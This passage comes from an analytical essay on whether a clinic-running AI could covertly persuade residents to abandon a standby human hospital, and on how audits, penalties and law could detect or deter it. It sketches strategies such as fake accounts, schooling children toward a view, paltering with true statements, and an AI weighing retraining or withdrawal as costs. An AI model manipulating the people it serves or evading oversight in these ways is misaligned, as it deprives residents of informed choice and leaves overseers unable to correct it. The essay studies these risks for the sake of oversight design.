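People's decisions are unlikely to be independent if they all talk to the same AI. An argument that one resident can't answer will probably trouble her neighbours too, and if the argument has a flaw, many of them will find it.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI's argument is strong and each person accepts it with probability 0.9999, and a 10% chance that it is weaker and each person accepts it with probability 0.90. Each person's overall chance of converting is still about 0.99, but the chance of converting all 1,000 people rises from 0.00004 to about 0.81. This doesn't help the AI when it needs to convert all 600,000 supporters, because about 60 of them would reject even the stronger argument.

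Under majority rule, the result is less predictable when supporters' conversions depend on one another. An AI that independently converts each supporter with probability 0.15 will convert very close to 90,000 and almost certainly miss its target. If its argument is equally likely to persuade 30% of supporters or none, the average is the same, but the AI succeeds half the time. It could improve those odds by testing arguments on small groups first. Dependence can also help the nurses' union, which might win back most of the converts with just one good rebuttal.

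### Rawls on why people keep disagreeing

The philosopher John Rawls thought that free people would never all come to want the same things. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that people who reason freely and competently still arrive at different religions, moral systems and philosophies of life, which he called comprehensive doctrines. They disagree because the evidence on hard questions is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgments are shaped by different life experiences. Rawls saw this disagreement as a normal result of freedom, and in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" he called it "a basic feature of democracy".

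*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* summarises Rawls's view that uniting a society on one doctrine takes the oppressive use of state power. His example was medieval Europe, which he thought could not have kept its shared Catholic faith without the Inquisition. If he was right, an AI that only persuades people could never bring them all to the same outlook.

But the hospital could lose its support even if people didn't all share an outlook. Rawls hoped that people with different doctrines could accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. An AI could seek the same kind of agreement on closing the hospital. It might promise religious residents that the savings would pay for hospice chaplains, and others that their taxes would fall. Both groups could then support closure while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

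A shared assistant also weakens two of Rawls's three reasons for expecting disagreement. People would still have different lives, but the assistant could choose much of the evidence they saw and suggest how to weigh it, without forcing anyone to agree. One could reply that Rawls's claim doesn't cover people who leave this much to an assistant, because they aren't reasoning freely, but while that may save his theory, it doesn't help the hospital.

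### What two German regimes achieved

The division of Germany tests how far a powerful state can change what people want. The occupying powers drew the border in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans on either side believed, and for the next 45 years East Germans lived under a communist state that controlled schools, the press and television. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared the two populations after reunification, using a large household survey that asked who should provide financial security for five groups, including the unemployed, the sick and the old.

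In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and families to say the state should do so. The gap was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, who had spent longer under communism.

People with a low opinion of the state may have been more likely to leave for the West, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if departures alone had caused the gap, each person's views should have stayed the same. Instead, the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002, and about two-thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their views. They predicted that the gap would almost close within 20 to 40 years of reunification, but when the survey repeated the questions in 2017, the narrowing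 had slowed sharply.

A shift of 15 points would close the standby hospital under majority rule, but 45% of residents would still want it, far more than the 10% rule requires. The East German state needed decades, as well as force, to achieve a shift of that size. About 3 million people left for the West before the state built the Berlin Wall in 1961, compared with just over 600,000 from then until the end of 1988. Many of them moved to join relatives or earn more, so not everyone who left was rejecting communism. Still, the state could make people fonder of its welfare provision without removing their wish to be able to leave.

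Nazi Germany concentrated its indoctrination on the young. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to test whether the effects had lasted. They counted a respondent as a committed antisemite if he or she gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. Among Germans born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. Those born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after allowing for differences such as education. Their answers to a wider set of questions were also, on average, 0.35 points more hostile on the same scale.

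These attitudes had lasted for more than 50 years after the regime fell, whereas the effect of a conversation with an AI shrinks to about 14% of its original size in ten months. But the Nazi regime had years of access to children, through teachers and a compulsory youth organisation. Places with more radio subscribers or cinema seats per person showed no larger effect, which suggests that mass media added little. Voigtländer and Voth think that schooling probably caused most of the effect, but comparing places couldn't test this directly because schools taught the same ideology everywhere. The effect of Nazi schooling is also hard to separate from that of the generation's other experiences, such as spending part of childhood in a war.

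The effect was strongest in places where many people had voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War, and much weaker where few had. The regime therefore strengthened an existing prejudice more easily than it created a new one. An AI would likewise probably have most success with residents who already doubted that the hospital was worth its cost, and those are the people it needs under majority rule. About nine in ten Germans born in the 1930s did not meet the strict definition of committed antisemites. Some had surely absorbed milder forms of the prejudice, or dropped it later, but views still varied widely despite the regime's near-total control over schooling.

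### Does a shared assistant make people think alike?

An assistant could narrow people's views without force by giving everyone much the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the answers of more than 70 language models were, using 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

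Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar by this measure. Even answers that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time. Answers in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither team measured how much people repeat one another when they answer the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably made the models' answers more varied.

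When 15 newer models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of their 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier or one of many other things. If residents' opinions followed this pattern, one view would easily win a majority, but the less common views might still add up to more than 10%.

However, most of that variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors in one answer. Of the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. A resident who asks for a single recommendation may therefore see less variety than the models can produce.

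Repetitive models don't necessarily make people think alike, since people can ignore what they read or hear other views elsewhere. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how it could happen through a feedback loop. In their model, people try to estimate some unknown quantity from their own observations and from the advice of one AI, which has itself learned from their opinions. Each person's opinion comes back to her as part of the AI's advice, and she mistakes it for new evidence. The group is certain never to settle on the right answer if

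(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person's reported opinion and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI's. A trust of 1 means accepting a reported opinion at full strength. With 100 people, both need to be only slightly above 0.1. With a million, slightly above 0.001 would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

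This loop breaks the independence assumption even if the AI doesn't intend it to. But it could just as easily make residents unanimous in wanting the hospital open as in wanting it closed, so an AI that hoped to save money would have to bias its advice. The model also leaves out the conversations residents have with each other.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by a small language model. On each of four topics, the group converged on an extreme view. This result is weak evidence about humans, because the same model played both the people and the AI they consulted.

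Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed, and they call it early-stage. They studied a year of messages that 167,062 people had sent to ChatGPT models through another website. The range of moral, political and religious concepts narrowed over the year in messages to GPT-4 but widened in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. People's messages also reflect what they use a chatbot for, which may have little to do with what they want from a health service.

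The evidence that models repeat themselves is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their users are coming to agree. Even if they are, the remaining minority's level of commitment may matter.

### What a committed minority can do

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) showed in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* that a fairly small group can change what everyone else does. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to always use the same alternative name.

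These people failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25%, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. They succeeded in the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one case, one more person made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% isn't a universal threshold, and their mathematical model gives a higher one when people remember more of their past interactions.

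If residents' views of the hospital worked like this, the AI would need about 250,000 allies who never wavered. That is harder than changing 100,000 minds, especially since most converts return to their old view. But the AI could invent allies by creating about 333,000 false accounts, which would make up a quarter of an online community that also included all million residents. Centola and colleagues raise a similar possibility, pointing to the people the Chinese government pays to post anonymously on social media.

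The same mechanism could also help the hospital. If the AI reduced support to 30%, the remaining supporters might still win back the others if they were determined enough. A rule that protects minorities has the further advantage of keeping the hospital open long enough for them to try.

Neither prediction is very secure, because the people in the experiment lost money whenever they failed to match their partner, but a resident can want a human doctor whatever her neighbours want. Cash in Sweden is more like the experiment, since a customer can pay in cash only if the shop accepts it. The hospital may become somewhat like cash, though, because each patient who leaves gives its doctors less practice and makes the hospital slightly less useful to the patients who remain.

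### Waiting for a new generation

An AI that plans far enough ahead might not need to change anybody's mind. Residents who want the hospital will eventually die, and the people who replace them may never come to want it. The AI would then have no converts who could return to their old view and need persuading again, and a survey asking residents whether they had changed their minds would show nothing unusual.

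Suppose one-sixtieth of the region's adults die each year and the same number of young people come of age. Suppose also that support for the hospital starts at 60% at every age and nobody changes their mind. The table shows how long the hospital would take to lose the support it needs.

| Hospital stays open while | No newcomers want it | 30% of newcomers want it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of residents want it | 10 years | 20 years |
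| 10% of residents want it | 50 years | never |
| Anyone wants it | 60 years | never |

Under majority rule, the wait would be about as long as some large public projects take. The AI would have to pay for the hospital in the meantime, so it would save nothing if it planned only ten years ahead. But waiting would require very little spending on persuasion, and the AI could also persuade some older residents while it waited.

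The 10% rule gives much better protection, provided some newcomers still want the hospital. The German evidence suggests that they would, because parents pass on many of their attitudes. In 2017, young adults born after reunification to East German parents were still more likely than their peers to want the state to support families and the old. On the other three questions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, Voigtländer and Voth found that in towns where Nazi indoctrination had been most effective, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than the towns' earlier voting would predict.

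Parents may find it harder to pass on a wish for something their children have never used. The students in Beijing had grown up with the Firewall, and few of them took much interest in foreign news until someone paid them to try it. A young person who has only ever had appointments with an AI might see the hospital as something her grandparents liked. If the AI also taught in the region's schools, it could encourage that view at the age when the Nazi regime's teaching seems to have had its most lasting effect.

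An inspector would find it difficult to decide whether anyone had manipulated a child who grew up with the AI. When an AI talks a 50-year-old out of wanting the hospital, the inspector can compare that person's views before and after. The child has no earlier view of the hospital, so the inspector would have to estimate what she would have wanted if she had grown up without the AI. One way to do this would be to raise the children of a few districts with both human doctors and AI clinics, then ask them at 18 which they would keep.

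## How much would the risk of being caught add to the price?

An AI that already has its patients' attention might need to spend only about $260,000 a year on persuasion to avoid a $40 million hospital bill. If it can reach and persuade enough people at that price, the risk of getting caught is the only large cost left.

The usual way to price such a risk comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. The expected penalty is roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, or *q* × *F* in the cost formula. A 10% chance each year of losing $200 million has an expected cost of $20 million a year, which would halve the most the AI could afford to pay per changed mind, from about $155 to about $77.

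The table shows how large the penalty must be before persuasion costs more than the hospital, if the AI has to change 260,000 minds a year.

| Chance of getting caught each year | At $1 per changed mind | At $74 per changed mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 10% | $397 million | $208 million |
| 50% | $79 million | $42 million |

In theory, a region can deter the AI equally well by catching it often and punishing it lightly, or by catching it rarely and punishing it severely. Severe punishment looks cheaper, because the region has to pay for audits but not for threats. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of conviction deterred criminals more than the severity of the sentence. An AI that maximises its expected score wouldn't give the chance of being caught this extra weight. But to threaten a severe enough punishment, the region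 would have to be able to take away something worth $4 billion to the AI.

### What an AI stands to lose

A fine won't deter an AI unless its objective includes money. The region can more plausibly threaten it with loss of trust, retraining or withdrawal from service.

Losing residents' trust would make later persuasion harder. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments on conspiracy theories and found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. But residents can't hold the influence against the AI unless they learn about it, and the people the AI misled in those experiments came away trusting AI more, so the region can't rely on residents to complain.

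The threat of retraining deters an AI only if the AI plans ahead and a retrained successor would serve its current objective less well. A chatbot that has only learned to please its users doesn't weigh future penalties, so the threat won't change what it does. Retraining can still correct it afterwards.

Withdrawal is probably the largest penalty, and its size depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Suppose the objective credits the AI with $100 million for every year it runs the clinics. With nine years left, withdrawal costs it $900 million, and a 4.4% chance of being caught each year is enough to make persuasion not worth $1 per person. With one year left, the chance has to be about 40%. Because persuasion fades, planning further ahead hardly increases what an AI can afford to pay for it, but does increase what the AI can lose. Planning further ahead may therefore make an AI safer here,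 which is the opposite of what Carroll and colleagues' theorem suggests for influence that lasts forever.

The threat also has to be credible. A region with no other doctors can't carry it out, so closing the standby hospital would remove most of the penalty for doing so.

The region also should not threaten withdrawal for every offence. If the AI loses everything for shifting opinion by one point, it has little more to lose by shifting it by ten. A penalty that grows with the size of the shift avoids this, but the region then has to measure the shift.

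### Why influence is easier to see in a crowd

Suppose a resident wanted the hospital in January and no longer wants it in June. She may have read one of the AI's arguments, talked to her sister or had a good experience at a clinic. Her answer may also vary slightly from day to day. Nobody can rerun those five months without the AI, and she may be wrong about why she changed her mind.

Most of this noise averages out in a large group. The natural test is to randomly assign people to two groups, give one the AI and the other no AI or a different one, and compare their views later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else.

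The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

where δ is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, meaning that if the AI had no effect, one test in twenty would report one anyway. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it finds a real effect of size δ four times out of five.

A single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations in Kalla's experiment, and detecting a shift of that size takes about 120 people per group. Eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, and detecting that shift takes about 13,600 people per group, far more than Kalla's study had. If residents' answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the smaller shift is less than one point. A service with ten million users could run the larger test on about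 0.3% of them.

The region may not need to look for effects that small, because a tiny shift in opinion doesn't close the hospital. The AI has to lower support from 60% to 50%, and a yes-or-no survey can detect that ten-point difference with about 385 people per group. If the AI lowers support by one point a year for ten years, detecting each year's change with a new test would take about 38,000 people per group. But if the region keeps the same comparison group for all ten years, 385 people per group are enough by the end. Detection is harder if support is already close to the threshold. At 52%, the AI has to lower support by only two points, and detecting that takes about 9,800 people per group.

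False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an AI that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to behave. At the 5% significance level, an AI that has influenced nobody still has a 2.5% chance each year of appearing to have lowered demand. Over ten annual tests, its chance of at least one false accusation is about 22%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from one in 20 to one in 1,000 requires only a little more than doubling the larger test, from 13,600 people per group to about 29,500.

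Dealing with conversations between residents requires surveying more people. If the AI persuades one resident and she persuades a neighbour in the comparison group, the two groups' views become more alike and the test understates the AI's influence. The region could assign whole towns instead of individuals, but people in the same town tend to think alike, so each extra person adds less information. If just 1% of the variation in views is between towns, and the region surveys 1,000 people in each, the larger test needs about 150 towns per group, or 300,000 people in total, nearly a third of the region.

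### Finding people the AI hasn't influenced

Once everyone uses the AI, no comparison group is left, but the standby hospital could provide one. If a lottery sent 13,600 residents there for all their care, the region could compare their views with other residents' views, and the doctors would get the practice they need. Those residents would go without whatever the AI does better. But without a service like this, the region loses its best way to find out why people stopped wanting one.

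Comparing two AIs is easier to arrange, but it measures only the difference between them. If both lower support for the hospital by eight points, the test shows no effect. This could easily happen, since Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give very similar answers. The region could also, as Kalla did, compare an AI with a version that lacks one behaviour, such as mentioning the hospital's cost. That test would clearly show the effect of whichever behaviour the auditors thought to remove.

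Even with good data, people may disagree about what to compare the result with. Carroll and colleagues use the term "natural reward evolution" for the baseline in which the AI does nothing. That baseline is easy to imagine for a system that recommends videos, but a clinic AI that did nothing would treat nobody, and demand for human doctors would rise sharply. The region would presumably want to compare its AI with one that treated patients equally well and never tried to affect their views on the hospital.

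Suppose support has fallen from 60% to 48%, and good clinics alone would have brought it down to 55%. The AI is responsible for 12 points if the auditors measure from 60%, but only seven if they measure from 55%. Closing the hospital required support to fall below 50%, so the AI's influence was decisive either way, but the size of the penalty might depend on which figure the auditors choose.

The natural baseline can also reveal influence that a before-and-after survey misses. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, has some unhealthy patterns of thought that he would eventually have questioned. A chatbot that optimises for his initial preferences encourages those patterns, so his views stay the same because of its influence. Similarly, if a scandal at a clinic would have raised support for the hospital from 60% to 65%, but the AI soothes patients so well that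 support stays at 60%, before-and-after surveys would show no change, while a comparison group would show a five-point gap.

A comparison group in the region wouldn't be a perfect guide to the natural baseline, though, because its members would still live among people who used the AI and vote for councillors who used it. The longer the AI has been running, the less anyone can know about what the region would be like without it.

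### Influence and manipulation

A randomised test measures how much the AI changed what people wanted, but not whether it did so fairly. Accurate figures on missed tumours could create a difference between the groups, just as lies could.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure both things. They tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, talked to the model for at least five turns and then rated their view again. Afterward they could act on their view, including with money.

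In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read information cards that were also one-sided. The comparison therefore measures what talking to the AI added beyond reading one-sided information, and it probably understates the AI's effect compared with no information at all.

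The model could change what people believed and did, but the number of manipulative tactics it used did not consistently predict how successful it was. An auditor who counts tactics in transcripts therefore can't reliably tell how far the AI moved people, and measuring that change won't show which tactics it used. The region needs both kinds of evidence to punish manipulation without also punishing good advice. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused part of the change.

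Results also differed between topics and countries. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind reports that the AI was least effective on health. This offers the hospital little reassurance, because the health studies were about which dietary supplements people preferred, and King warns that success on one topic doesn't predict success on another.

Somebody then has to decide which influence was acceptable, and it isn't obvious whose opinion should count. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging, and eventually she eats badly and feels fine about it. The earlier Alice would have been horrified, but the later Alice approves of what the assistant did, so an auditor who interviews only the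 later Alice will find no problem.

The auditors may be in her position too. An auditor who has used the AI clinics for twenty years may see falling demand for the hospital as common sense. Her views can't change the arithmetic of a randomised test, but they can affect which survey question she chooses, which baseline she uses and how large a shift she finds worrying. The region could reduce this problem by settling those choices before the AI arrives and by hiring auditors from places that use a different AI or none. Neither would help much if most of the world used the same AI.

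### What the law punishes

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to providers outside Europe if they put their systems on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

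The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be €700 million, so a 6% chance of the full fine each year would roughly cancel the saving from closing the hospital. The company would pay the fine, not the AI, but this gives the company a strong reason to train the AI differently. A region that builds and runs its own AI may face a smaller fine or none, because the Act lets each country decide how far to fine public bodies.

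The ban might not apply to the hospital. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, Article 5 prohibits these techniques only if they cause "significant harm" or are likely to. A resident who loses interest in the standby hospital may be no worse off until the AI clinics fail. The loss to each of a million people could also be too small to count as significant harm, even if the region lost its only alternative to the clinics. And the ban wouldn't apply if the AI used only fair arguments.

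The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the ban may still break other rules, such as Europe's data protection law. An AI that used a patient's medical worries to choose its arguments could break that law.

Enforcement has been slow to start. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities responsible, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Denmark passed the first national law in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*.

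The EU's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), companies must also now tell users when they are dealing with an AI. A recent amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change these dates. Telling patients that they are talking to an AI protects them much less than telling them that it is trying to persuade them, and the patients of an AI clinic already know that they are talking to an AI.

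None of this gives a figure for *q*. The ban doesn't require anyone to keep a comparison group, and without one a regulator would struggle to show that the AI caused a slow fall in demand. The chance of a fine for slow influence through honest-sounding advice is probably close to zero at present.

### What companies test for

AI companies have begun to check for manipulation before they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that they could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold to the public, the company must develop safeguards and argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company calls the threshold exploratory and may change it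 substantially.

The threshold is part of the framework's rules on misuse, so it mainly concerns people who would use a model to manipulate others, whereas a health AI that lowered demand to save money would be acting without anyone's instruction. The framework recommends only moderate security against theft for models that reach the threshold, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. That may be right for an election campaign, but in the hospital the harm would be hard to notice because it is slow.

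Google DeepMind also decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes some changes in the latest version but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

Tests for harmful manipulation have expanded quickly. When Google DeepMind published its first results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it left out how often the model used manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues reported that figure four months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation and includes testing by outsiders. Elon Musk's xAI also tests for manipulation, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it beside cyberattacks and weapons as a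 dangerous capability.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people of extreme positions such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to, but Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request without being jailbroken.

All of these tests give the model something to argue for, then measure how well or how willingly it argues. The worry about a reversibility mandate is that the AI would develop such a goal from its own objective while doing its ordinary job. Only monitoring after release could show whether this happens, and it would need comparison groups, which companies don't yet seem to publish.

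### Requiring the truth

A region could also make persuasion less effective by requiring the AI to say only true things. The best evidence comes from experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4o with its standard safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when told to promote it. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points. Its ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories hardly changed.

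Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations, where the AI often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When the AI did argue for the theory with accurate claims, its effect was 64% of the usual size.

If a rule of this kind cut the health AI's effect by the full two-thirds, the price of a changed mind would triple. An AI that had been paying $74 would pay about $222, well above its break-even price of $155, and would be better off keeping the hospital. If the AI kept 64% of its effect, it would pay about $116, and persuasion would still be cheaper. An AI that had been paying $1 wouldn't be deterred in either case.

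The smaller reduction seems a better guide, and even that may be too optimistic. Fact-checks rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false, so an AI that had to tell the truth could say little in support of them. But plenty of true statements support the claim that a standby hospital isn't worth $40 million a year. The AI could report that its clinics miss fewer tumours than human doctors do, and leave out that nobody has seen them cope with a long power cut.

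Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements, and they found signs of it in their experiments. A fact-checker who examined each sentence would have found little to object to in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In those conversations, the AI still raised belief by 11 to 12 points when it was free to lie, and by 5 when it wasn't.

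A company can apparently train a model to take into account the overall impression it gives. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even when the researchers allowed it to invent evidence, and people who talked to it ended up believing the theories 14 points less. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied. But a model can recognise a conspiracy theory fairly easily, whereas reasonable people disagree about what a fair summary of the case for the hospital would include.

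To test for omissions, the region could show one random group of residents the AI's case and another group the same case with a reply from the nurses' union. If the reply restored ten points of support, the AI had left out something that mattered to people. Detecting a change of that size would take about 385 residents in each group. The union might also mislead people with true statements, so the AI should get a chance to answer.

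Corrections worked well in the experiments. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people almost 6 points more sceptical than when they arrived. A correction could also undo the health AI's campaign as well as expose it, but it would have to supply missing facts instead of rebutting false claims, and nobody tried that in these experiments.

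The participants also heard the correction within minutes. With an annual audit, a year might pass before anyone noticed a problem, and the council would need more time to act. Unless the hospital has to stay open for at least that long after its support falls below half, the correction could restore demand only after the doctors have left.
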